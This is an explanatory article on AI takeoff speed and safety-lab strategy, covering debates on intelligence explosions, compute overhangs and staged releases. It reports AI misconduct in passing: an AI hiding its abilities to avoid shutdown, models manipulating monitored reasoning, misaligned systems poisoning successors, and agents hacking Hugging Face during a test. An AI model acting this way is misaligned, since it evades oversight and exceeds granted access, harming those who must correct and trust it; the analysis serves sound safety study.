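# Fear of a fast AI takeoff: the reasoning, its effect on safety-focused labs, and its critics

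## What takeoff speed means

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. The usual starting point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. The end point is superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all of that work. Some researchers expect the takeoff between these points to last days, others decades, and a fair number of people expect no takeoff at all.

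The length of a takeoff matters mainly because of alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including in new situations. If a takeoff lasts decades, researchers can find a fault in one generation of systems and correct it in the next, but a takeoff of weeks leaves almost no time to do this. Many safety researchers therefore fear a short takeoff more than a long one. Their fear has shaped how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable systems, release their models and set their safety thresholds.

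### From Good's argument to Bostrom's scale

The reasoning goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (Good, 1966). Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is an early form of the alignment problem. Good nevertheless wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century.

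Researchers now call Good's loop recursive self-improvement. People use AI to build better AI, which then builds even better AI. The loop is "full" when no human takes part. In current usage, an intelligence explosion occurs when AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of it happen in months or less.

Good gave a reason to expect the loop but not any particular speed. Each round of improvement might come faster than the last because the designer has become smarter, or slower because the easy improvements have already been made. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has argued since the 2000s that takeoff would be fast, opened *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with Good's paragraph. He treated speed as a question of growth rates, asking how much a mind gains when it reinvests its abilities in improving itself.

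The philosopher Nick Bostrom put lengths of time on the question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A slow takeoff, in the classes that AI Impacts, a research group, takes from the book, lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Behind the classes stands a simple equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, sets out:

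Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, because success attracts money and talent. He expected it to rise much faster after "crossover", the point after which the system itself contributes most of that effort. He also thought recalcitrance would probably fall. He therefore thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

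Crossover is hard to reach, as the guide shows with the example of Google. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. This kind of feedback has little effect until a product supplies most of what its makers need. According to the guide, Bostrom had not shown that an AI project would reach crossover quickly.

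Later writers use Bostrom's scale more loosely. "Fast" now usually means anything from days to months, and "slow" means years or decades. Even a slow takeoff would be quick by historical standards. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, points out that people who expect a slow takeoff still think the world will go from automated science to something unrecognisable within years.

### Speed, continuity, timelines and concentration

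Takeoff speed and timelines are easy to confuse. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, part of an AI safety textbook, distinguishes timelines, which concern when transformative AI might arrive, from takeoff speed, which concerns what happens afterwards. The two can vary independently. Someone might expect AGI in two years followed by a thirty-year takeoff, or AGI in fifty years followed by a one-week takeoff. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI hold the first sort of view, expecting AGI very soon but any transformation of the physical world much later.

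A takeoff is continuous if there are no large jumps in ability from one system to the next. A jump might come from a single missing insight, or from a compute overhang, which is existing computing power that nobody yet uses for AI. A takeoff can be fast without such jumps, though people often assume it can't. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with a thought experiment in which an AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. After five years its IQ is about 24, and the system is still a curiosity. After six years its IQ is 73, and after seven it is 219. The system crosses nearly the whole human range in that last year, even though its growth rate never changes.

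Smooth progress might also be fast because training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained one can run many copies. Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* estimated in 2023 that OpenAI had enough chips to run GPT-4, its leading model at the time, on about 300,000 tasks at once. If a later model matched the company's own researchers, its research staff could grow from hundreds to tens of millions without any break in the trend of model quality.

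Even careful writers sometimes confuse the speed of a takeoff with its continuity. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, usually says only "slow takeoff". *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay that sets out the case for his position, adds "continuous" to state what he probably means.

The last of the four is how widely developers share in the progress. Alexander writes that in a sudden takeoff, whoever has the first powerful AI controls what follows, while in a gradual one, the usual messy political and economic competition decides the outcome. A faster takeoff makes a lead more valuable. Cotra gives the example of a country six months ahead in AI. If takeoff is fast enough, that lead could become one of centuries in weapons technology. This would give the country a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to impose its will on everyone else. But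 even a very fast takeoff would begin with several leaders if several developers reached the same point within days of one another.

### Christiano's test

"Human-level" and "superintelligent" are imprecise end points for measuring a takeoff. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world economic output instead. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The four years must end before the single year begins, since otherwise any four-year interval containing the one-year doubling would meet the test.

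World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. Christiano was asking, in effect, whether the world economy will grow at around 19% a year for several years before its growth reaches 100%. He thought it probably would, but gave about a one in three chance that it wouldn't.

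A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works out what this requires in the simplest case, where AI can substitute perfectly for human workers. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, which raises the total from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI was producing about one eighty-first of what humans did. Over those four years, AI alone almost doubled the total, and ordinary growth makes up the difference, so the takeoff just counts as slow. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the economy would first double within a year when AI started the year producing only an eighth as much as humans, with no four-year doubling beforehand. The takeoff would then count as fast, even though AI output grew smoothly.

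In a slow takeoff, as Christiano uses the term, AI changes the world sooner than in a fast one. Weaker systems transform the economy before superintelligence arrives, so at every date before its arrival AI has had more effect than it would have had in a fast takeoff. The blogger Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, suspects that superintelligence would also arrive earlier in a slow takeoff, because AI would be helping to build AI throughout. Raemon worries that policymakers will hear "slow" and conclude that they have plenty of time, and would prefer the terms "smooth" and "sharp" to "slow" and "fast".

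Yudkowsky thought the word "sooner" was a trick. In the chat log published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he objected that the two sides don't agree on when superintelligence will arrive, and that people who expect a sharp takeoff may also expect it early. On his graph, the slow curve starts rising shortly before the fast one peaks, and peaks later. A slow takeoff brings large effects sooner relative to superintelligence, but whether they come at an earlier date depends on when one expects superintelligence.

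### Objections to measuring takeoff by output

Yudkowsky objected more fundamentally to using economic output to measure takeoff. New technology has to get past regulators and hesitant buyers before it shows up in growth figures. He noted that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay is "bureaucratic time", so an AI that did the design in an hour would change little. He expected world output to stay on trend until some AI became powerful enough to bypass the institutions holding it back, and by then, in his view, everyone would be about to die. Alexander adds that the figures could also mislead because an AI that expected its operators to shut it down might hide its abilities until it no longer had to.

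AI-driven growth can also be hard to see in economic totals, even if nobody hides or blocks anything. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. The AI part can grow steadily for years while remaining too small to noticeably affect world output. By the time it does, it is close to dominating that output.

Christiano replied that anyone who thinks money and benchmark scores are the wrong measures should propose another, and that he would predict gradual change in that one too. This is a fair demand, because a jump is very hard to test for if no one can name in advance a measure that would show it.

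Whether an AI takeoff looks gradual or sudden can depend on how it is measured. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguishes "capabilities takeoff speed", how quickly AI itself improves, from "impact takeoff speed", how quickly its effect on the world grows. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measured the time between AI that could do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Astral Codex Ten explains that this measure counts the jobs AI is capable of doing, even if no employer has adopted it. Cotra prefers to look at physical technology such as batteries, materials and robots. She asks how many years of progress at the old human pace would fit into one calendar year after AI had automated the scientists' thinking. In the fast takeoff she describes, progress in physical technology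 barely speeds up while AI software improves rapidly, and then centuries of progress happen within months.

### Whether weaker AI would transform the world first

The dispute over "slow" and "fast" takeoff is about what the world will look like just before the strongest AI arrives. *MIRI Conversations* summarises the two positions in a September 2021 debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky. In Christiano's "soft takeoff", AI has already had a major impact on society by the time AGI arrives, after several years of wild economic growth. In Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff", AGI arrives as a phase change in a world that still looks fairly normal.

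Christiano argued that AI will develop the way technology usually does. In his view, before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which would still transform the economy. Computers, ships and chess programs all improved along fairly regular curves.

Yudkowsky accepted that there would be precursors but denied that they would matter much. He argued that a design with 95% of the final technology might have less than 10% of the final effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to, but it produced no useful power. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas handled even a tenth as many transactions. His favourite example was that chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human impact on the planet.

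Christiano responded to the chimpanzee argument by saying that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so large, easy gains in those skills went unused until humans came upon them. AI companies select directly for usefulness, he argued, so they would pick up such gains as they appeared. Yudkowsky replied that a fairly small change to a brain that evolved for a chimpanzee's life had still opened up an enormous range of new skills at once, so AI developers might come across a similar change before their weaker products had time to spread through the economy.

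Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed in the same way about self-improvement. Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come well before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky thought the gap might be a month or less. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones but grows without limit if each produces 1.001.

Alexander sided mostly with Christiano. He argued that programming assistants were already making AI research a little easier, so AI had in a sense begun to speed up its own development, and anyone predicting a sudden jump soon needed specific evidence for it. That seems right, within limits. Yudkowsky's examples show that small differences in design can have huge effects, so smooth progress isn't guaranteed, but they don't show how often this happens, and both sides could keep producing analogies indefinitely.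 Christiano's view also depends on heavy investment. He attributed past leaps, such as that of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, to thin investment that had left gaps unfilled, and expected far fewer of them once trillions of dollars went into AI. The two struggled to find predictions that would distinguish their views, because progress would look equally steady under either view until a sudden jump occurred.

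Many policy choices depend on how fast takeoff would be. In the slow takeoff Christiano expects, governments and researchers get visible warning and can practise on weaker systems. In the fast one Yudkowsky expects, safety methods have to be ready beforehand and work the first time. Some who fear a fast takeoff conclude that developers should build AI early and release it in small steps, so that society can adapt. Others want to limit how fast AI may improve AI, or want AI to do the safety research while there is time. Yudkowsky and his allies answer that no speed is safe until someone has solved alignment. Some critics think a slow takeoff could be just as dangerous, and others don't expect a fast one. Much of the disagreement is over two factual questions: whether automated AI research would keep accelerating, and whether slowing down would make AI any safer.

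## The case that a fast takeoff is more dangerous

Five premises support the fear of a fast takeoff, and someone can reject one and keep the rest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) includes three of them, about human oversight, physical defences and the balance of power. Chan and Winter's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind current AI. They consider an intelligence explosion possible on preliminary evidence, including estimates of the returns to research effort, but are unsure what it would do to society. AI might become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it does so in general, which would give people more time to respond.

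### Fewer months mean fewer corrections

Nobody can yet predict from theory how a newly trained model will behave. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them and become harder to interpret as models become more capable. A model may behave well in the situations its training covered and badly in a new one. Pachocki doubts that anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of when this happens, at least without help from more powerful AI. For now, developers learn by building a model, watching what it does and changing the next one.

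Safety methods can also become less effective as models improve. OpenAI relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. The company tries not to reward or penalise this reasoning in training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. A method that worked for one generation of models may therefore need repair a few generations later, which also takes time.

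Suppose that a safety problem takes nine months to find and fix, and that a takeoff consists of ten generations of models, all of which would have the problem if nobody fixed it. If the takeoff lasts five years, a new generation arrives every six months. The first two generations have the problem, but the fix is ready before the third, so the other eight benefit from it. Even if each fix exposes another nine-month problem, developers can fix six in a row before the takeoff ends. If the takeoff lasts six months, a new generation arrives about every 18 days. All ten have the problem, because the fix isn't ready until three months after the takeoff ends.

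Anthropic's chief executive wants to slow AI progress for much the same reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for pacing, or slowing capability gains without stopping them, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*), and believes that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

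But the nine months in the example might shrink. AI that speeds up capability research could speed up safety research too. If it made safety research ten times faster, the fix would take 27 days and reach the third generation of the six-month takeoff, as it did in the five-year one. There is some evidence that AI can help with safety research. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic had AI agents develop training methods against ten common alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. However, people already knew about those failures and had ways to measure them. Noticing that something is wrong may take up a large part of the nine months, and the experiment didn't test that.

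A longer takeoff can also add danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of moving to a stronger model from the danger of having a model of a given strength in the world. Moving to a stronger model is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a year, unless people learn something in the meantime. The danger of having the model in the world accumulates over time. At a constant 1% a month, it would reach about 6% after six months and about 45% after five years.

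Extra time therefore helps only if safety research is productive enough to outweigh the longer exposure. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The starting level of risk is also a matter of judgment. Gan's scenario uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of a 75% chance of losing control of AI over an 18-month takeoff at full speed.

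Pachocki gives a different reason to doubt that safety improves just because time passes. Much of the progress on alignment and monitoring so far has come from progress in AI itself. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, became possible because developers had built models that reason in words. If developers learn about safety from building new models, they might learn little from a longer wait between them. But both takeoffs in the example have ten generations, and only the longer one leaves time to study each before the next arrives. Pachocki himself wants to direct automated research towards safety and to slow development where confidence in safety is lacking.

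The premise holds as long as some part of finding and fixing a problem can't speed up along with everything else. That seems likely, since developers often have to wait for a fault to appear, but the size of that part is unknown.

### More people would work on the problem

In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, asked which speed of takeoff would be better. They thought people had discussed this much less than which speed was more likely. They favoured a slow takeoff, mainly because much more safety work would get done.

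Safety researchers who don't know what form AGI will take may spend years on problems that never arise. A slow takeoff would give them time to work on the threat once they understood it much better. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought this could make the work several times more valuable.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a larger gain from the increased amount of safety work. Once AGI seemed imminent, they argued, public support for safety work might match or exceed support for work on climate change, and the amount of work might grow to "perhaps hundreds of times the total" done before. If the work became three times as valuable and there was a hundred times as much of it, its total value would rise 300-fold. Some research has to happen in sequence because each result depends on the one before, so extra people can't speed it up much. They accepted this but expected the amount of extra work to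 matter more. A slower takeoff would also leave more time for sequential research.

They advised people who could influence the speed of takeoff to generally push for a slow one, but advised technical safety researchers to generally prepare for a fast one. They reasoned that few others would have time to contribute in a fast takeoff, so each piece of early work would count for more.

These aims can conflict. AI modelled closely on the brain would probably be hard to understand and control, which would be bad in a fast takeoff. But if it is hard to understand, it may also have trouble improving itself, so developing it could make a fast takeoff less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought people might prefer it for that reason. They also worried that warnings about recursive self-improvement could encourage someone to attempt it.

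A reader of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether the argument depends on how hard alignment is. It does to some extent, because extra work changes the outcome only if the difficulty falls between two extremes. If alignment is easy, a few researchers might solve it even in a fast takeoff, and if it is hard enough, hundreds of times as much work might still fail. Someone replied that this calls for only a modest adjustment, because no existing argument about the difficulty of alignment is very robust. This is reasonable, but it also means that nobody can say how much a hundredfold increase in work would improve safety.

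The public also has to notice a takeoff before it can respond. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use the relevant AI systems internally, so AI could take over much of their research without outsiders knowing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a case in which capability rises quickly inside laboratories while products spread slowly, so outsiders see little until companies decide to release something. A slow takeoff gives the public more time to find out, but if companies kept their best models to themselves, the extra researchers might not join even after several years.

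Public attention may also speed up AI development, because the demonstrations that alarm the public can excite investors. Cotton-Barratt and Ord counted the extra safety work but not the extra capability work that might come with it. Their argument is strongest if safety research, which started out very small, grows by a larger factor than capability research.

### People drop out of the research process

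When AI can write code and run experiments within minutes, the person checking the results becomes the slowest part of the process. A company racing its competitors then has a reason to check less. At Anthropic, according to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Work that AI did on its own, with only broad human oversight, rose from 1% of the company's research and development in March 2026 to 26% in August.

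Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company. It also quotes an employee who has days when everything breaks, can't work out why, and then realises "I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore."

Chan and colleagues expect that as people do less of the research, they will lose the opportunity to notice faults and the expertise to fix them. AI could do some of the checking instead, but nobody has found a way to make it do this reliably, and recent models have become harder to oversee.

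A fault in one model can also pass to its successors. Pachocki explains that developers commonly use AI to judge whether a model's actions fit a set of written principles, and reward the model accordingly. If the judge overlooks a certain kind of deception, training may reward the new model for it, and the new model may overlook the same deception when it judges its own successor. This can happen without the AI intending it. Chan and colleagues also consider that a misaligned system might deliberately "poison" the development of later ones. They note that AI agents have already acted outside their intended limits, as when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

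Faults accumulate over many generations if each generation adds more than it removes. If a fault appears in one task in 1,000 in the first generation and becomes 50% more common with each new one, it appears in about one task in 26 by the tenth. If each generation instead removes a fifth of the faults it inherits, the rate falls to about one in 7,500.

Anthropic thinks alignment could get worse or better as AI models build their successors. Today's rare cases of misalignment could compound until people lose control. Models could also turn out to be aligned and skilled enough to solve problems that people haven't solved, or wise enough to stop development if they can't solve them. The company adds that people may be unable to build the tools needed to tell which is happening.

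This premise depends more on automation than on speed. If a company handed over its research gradually over ten years, faults could still pass from one model to the next. Speed makes the problem worse because it leaves less time to find the faults. If a thorough examination of a model takes a month and a new generation arrives every 18 days, each model will have a successor before its examination is finished. A longer takeoff would let people stay involved, but they would still have to choose to, and competition would still give companies a reason not to wait for them.

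### Physical defences take longer

AI can speed up design and computation more easily than manufacturing or transport. This difference is dangerous where defenders depend more on slow physical work than attackers do. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

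Suppose attackers can design one new virus a year and it takes a year to get a vaccine to everyone. If AI makes design ten times as fast but delivery no faster, ten new viruses can appear during a single vaccination campaign, and defenders fall steadily behind. Developers might also build a model that can help design a pathogen before they have adequate safeguards against misuse, which could add to the problem.

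Chan and colleagues think attack and defence in cybersecurity could keep pace with each other, since AI can speed up both, but slow procedures in human organisations may still hold defenders back. Anthropic's experience suggests such delays are already happening. In the first weeks of a project to secure important software, its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and the main difficulty became fixing them fast enough.

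Attackers may also need to do slow physical work. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) illustrates this with simulated agents that test hypotheses. On a hard version of the task, in which 75% of the material was noise, a superintelligent agent was 7.5 times as fast as an ordinary one because the ordinary agent wasted time on unproductive hypotheses. The superintelligent agent took 13 steps, only one more than on the easier version. Greater intelligence reduced the number of wasted tests but did not shorten each test. If every step were a month-long laboratory experiment, even the superintelligent agent would need more than a year.

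Chan and colleagues have a similar doubt. They accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and compliance with regulation all take time. This is a good objection where a threat requires new physical technology, but it is weaker for cyberattacks, which can do great damage without any. It also doesn't fully answer the vaccine example, because a single laboratory could spend a year developing a pathogen, but the vaccine would then have to reach billions of people.

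Defenders may also need stronger AI quickly. Pachocki considers this the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models at speed, since people will need them to secure infrastructure and invent new protections against other AI systems. If only the careful developers slow down, they may delay the defences without delaying the threats. But Pachocki warns against using the need for defence as an excuse for recklessness. The argument also applies mainly when only some developers slow down, because in a takeoff that was slow everywhere, the threats would arrive later too.

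### A small lead can become decisive

In the ten-generation example, a developer with a three-month lead is half a generation ahead if the takeoff lasts five years, and five generations ahead if it lasts six months. Rivals might hardly notice a lead of half a generation but be unable to close one of five.

Chan and colleagues fear that such a gap would undermine the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another. Those checks work only while no one can think and act far more effectively than everyone else. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Rivals who saw this coming might threaten or attack it first, so the danger could begin before anyone had gained the advantage.

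Power could also shift within a country. People with secret access to the best systems might use them to persuade key decision-makers. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs many officials and soldiers to cooperate. In the longer run, AI could take over important work of the state, leaving fewer people whose refusal could stop a takeover. Pachocki has a related concern about AI in general, that a few people with a large computer could soon do what once took thousands of experts.

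Ho and Whitfill (2025) warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that in a fast takeoff, companies might focus on automating AI research instead of selling products across the economy. Economic and military power could then become much more concentrated before most of the world knew what was happening.

Rivals might still catch up by copying the leader or making the same discoveries, and Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power. They cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. This lag would matter more in a faster takeoff, since four months is a fifteenth of a five-year takeoff but two thirds of a six-month one.

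The leader would also need time to turn better AI into power over others. Building weapons and factories takes materials and testing, so a rival might catch up in AI before the leader had built much with it. The premise is therefore more convincing for cyberattacks and political persuasion, which need little manufacturing, than for conventional military strength. Chan and colleagues add that AI could even make the world more stable if it mostly improved abilities that favour defence.

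Having many rivals is also not clearly better than having one leader. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a slow takeoff to leave several parties with powerful AI, because its creators would license copies and competitors would have time to develop alternatives. They thought this would keep something closer to the existing balance of power and make the failure of any one system matter less, but they did not think it was clearly better overall. Competition between many powerful systems could bring its own dangers.

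### What AI researchers think of the danger

Many AI researchers share at least part of this fear. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

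The most common concern, raised in 18 transcripts, was that automated research would make other AI risks worse. The concern most directly about speed came up in 17 transcripts. The study calls it adaptation lag, the fear that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control it. Power concentration came up in only six.

These numbers don't estimate opinion across the field. Of the 182 people the researchers invited, 25 took part, and the sample wasn't random. Seven participants came from searches of the published literature, eight from conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. Field and colleagues deliberately included people with contrarian views, but those who already worried about the subject may still have been more willing to discuss it. Field alone developed the categories for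 the answers, so the study doesn't measure whether another reader would have sorted them the same way.

Some participants feared automated research without being confident that it would lead to explosive growth. Twenty of the 25 participants considered automated research a severe risk, and 16 transcripts contained technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 participants must have held both views. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

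Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work through steady improvements, while academics were more sceptical and more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. One company researcher had seen people's objections to rapid progress turn out to be false. Some sceptics replied that companies depend on investors and have an incentive to exaggerate. Academics face pressures too, and one PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers see the newest systems first, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join such companies, so the company researchers' greater confidence is only weak evidence that they are right.

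Opinions may also have changed since the interviews, which ended about six months before the period when Anthropic recorded its steep rise in lightly supervised AI work.

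## The case for building early and releasing step by step

At OpenAI, fear of a fast takeoff became a reason to build AGI sooner. In February 2023, three months after releasing ChatGPT, the company published *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, in which Sam Altman argued that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. In a note to the post, he sorted possible futures by when AGI arrives and how fast the takeoff is, and wrote that many at the company thought the "safest quadrant" was short timelines with a slow takeoff.

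Long timelines with a slow takeoff would seem even safer, since people would have more time before the takeoff and just as much during it. Altman's argument therefore depends on the claim that building AGI soon makes a slow takeoff more likely. He argued that developers would find it easier to coordinate and that there would be "less of a compute overhang", reasons that Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* later quoted against him. A slow takeoff would give researchers more time to learn from real systems how to make them safe, and everyone else more time to adapt.

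The coordination premise is mostly that a few developers can agree to slow down more easily than many can. In early 2023 only a handful of companies, all Western, could train the most capable models, and several of their leaders took the danger seriously. If AGI took another twenty years, cheaper chips and published research might let dozens of companies and several governments compete, and an agreement to slow down would need all of them. Altman expected that developers would need such an agreement at critical moments. OpenAI's charter also commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to start helping that project.

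### How a compute overhang works

A compute overhang builds up when the computing power available to developers grows faster than the amount they use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the computing power behind the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. If this growth continues, the largest run will use 4 times today's computing power after one year, 16 times after two and 64 times after three. Now suppose governments cap training runs at today's size for those three years, while factories keep making chips and investors keep setting money aside. When the cap ends, a developer can go straight to a run 64 times as large. The resulting model arrives at about the same time as it would have without the cap, but nobody has first spent a year studying a model trained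 with 4 or 16 times today's computing power.

The jump is this large only if everything except training carries on as normal. If investment and research stop too, growth resumes from 1 at the old rate. The actual jump would be somewhere between these extremes, according to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. The table includes a middle case, in which the computing power available for a training run doubles each year during the pause instead of quadrupling.

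| Years from now | No pause | Pause, full catch-up | Pause, partial catch-up | Pause, no catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 64 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 32 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 128 | 16 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 512 | 64 |

In the middle case, the largest run jumps eightfold when the cap ends and takes another 18 months to reach 64. The harm from this jump depends on the size at which models become dangerous. If that size is 16, developers still go from 16 to 64 at the normal speed, so the pause doesn't shorten their time in the dangerous range. If it is 4, they skip the first part of that range. With full catch-up, they jump straight to 64 in either case.

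AI Impacts has several reasons to doubt that developers would catch up fully. Developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one, and their products bring in money, staff and data for the next. A pause would slow this learning and reduce these resources. A cap that rises gradually also leaves less of an overhang than one that disappears overnight. A policy that makes computing power more expensive, instead of capping its use, needn't create an overhang.

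Undiscovered methods can have a similar effect to unused chips. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tries to reconstruct OpenAI's reasoning. He describes an AI somewhat smarter than people in a world that has done little AI research. It might find many easy ways to get more out of existing chips and become far smarter before anyone noticed. If people had already found those methods, the AI would need more chips to improve, which take time to buy, and a very large order would attract attention.

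### Why a late month may be worth more

Even if building early lengthens the takeoff, it leaves less time before AGI arrives. Suppose that with patient development AGI arrives in ten years and takeoff lasts one year, while with rapid development AGI arrives in five years and takeoff lasts three. Rapid development gives up 60 months before AGI to gain 24 months after it. If nothing else differs, rapid development is better only if a month of safety work during takeoff is worth more than two and a half months of it before AGI.

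Safety research might well be more useful when it is done closer to AGI. As Alexander points out, an alignment researcher studying industrial robot arms in the 1970s would have learned nothing useful about today's AI. Researchers in 2023 could study how to stop a chatbot from saying offensive things, but not how to stop an AGI from inventing weapons, because no AGI existed. AI Impacts adds that people will have a clearer view of the situation as AGI gets close, and perhaps political opportunities that they lack now. Cotton-Barratt and Ord favoured a slow takeoff partly for this reason.

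A longer takeoff may also make warnings more useful, because it would put more time between the first serious accident and the systems that could do far worse. Alexander imagines an AI that frightens everyone, perhaps by killing a few people with a drone. If this happened five years before superintelligence, governments might have time to respond, but five months might not be enough.

A similar argument applies to a developer's lead. A company two years ahead of less careful rivals can slow down for two years without falling behind, but only once. If it waits until just before dangerous models appear, its researchers get two more years with models much more relevant than the weak ones they would have if it slowed down early. On this argument, a careful company should continue at full speed for now and save its lead for later.

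Alexander doubted all of this. The alignment researchers he spoke to already had as much work as they could handle with existing models, and would have preferred to understand those before the next generation came out. One told him that the argument had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. This suggests that the value of a month of alignment research rises fastest when the first useful models appear and more slowly after that, which weakens the case for hurrying once they exist.

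The harm from hurrying is also more certain than the benefit. Companies have more influence over when AGI arrives than over how long takeoff lasts, which may depend mainly on the technology. Alexander noted that Metaculus, a forecasting site, had moved its estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. He thought the change was probably too large, but if it was right, alignment researchers had eight years left instead of twenty. Losing that time would be worthwhile only if companies later used their lead for safety instead of profitable products, and governments responded sensibly to a crisis.

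### From GPT-2 to a continuous path

OpenAI was releasing models in steps well before 2023. In February 2019, its *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released a version with 124 million parameters that month, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

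*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that this "staged release" was meant to allow time between releases to analyse risks and benefits. Researchers used some of that time to test how convincing GPT-2 was. In results OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. When OpenAI released the full model, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

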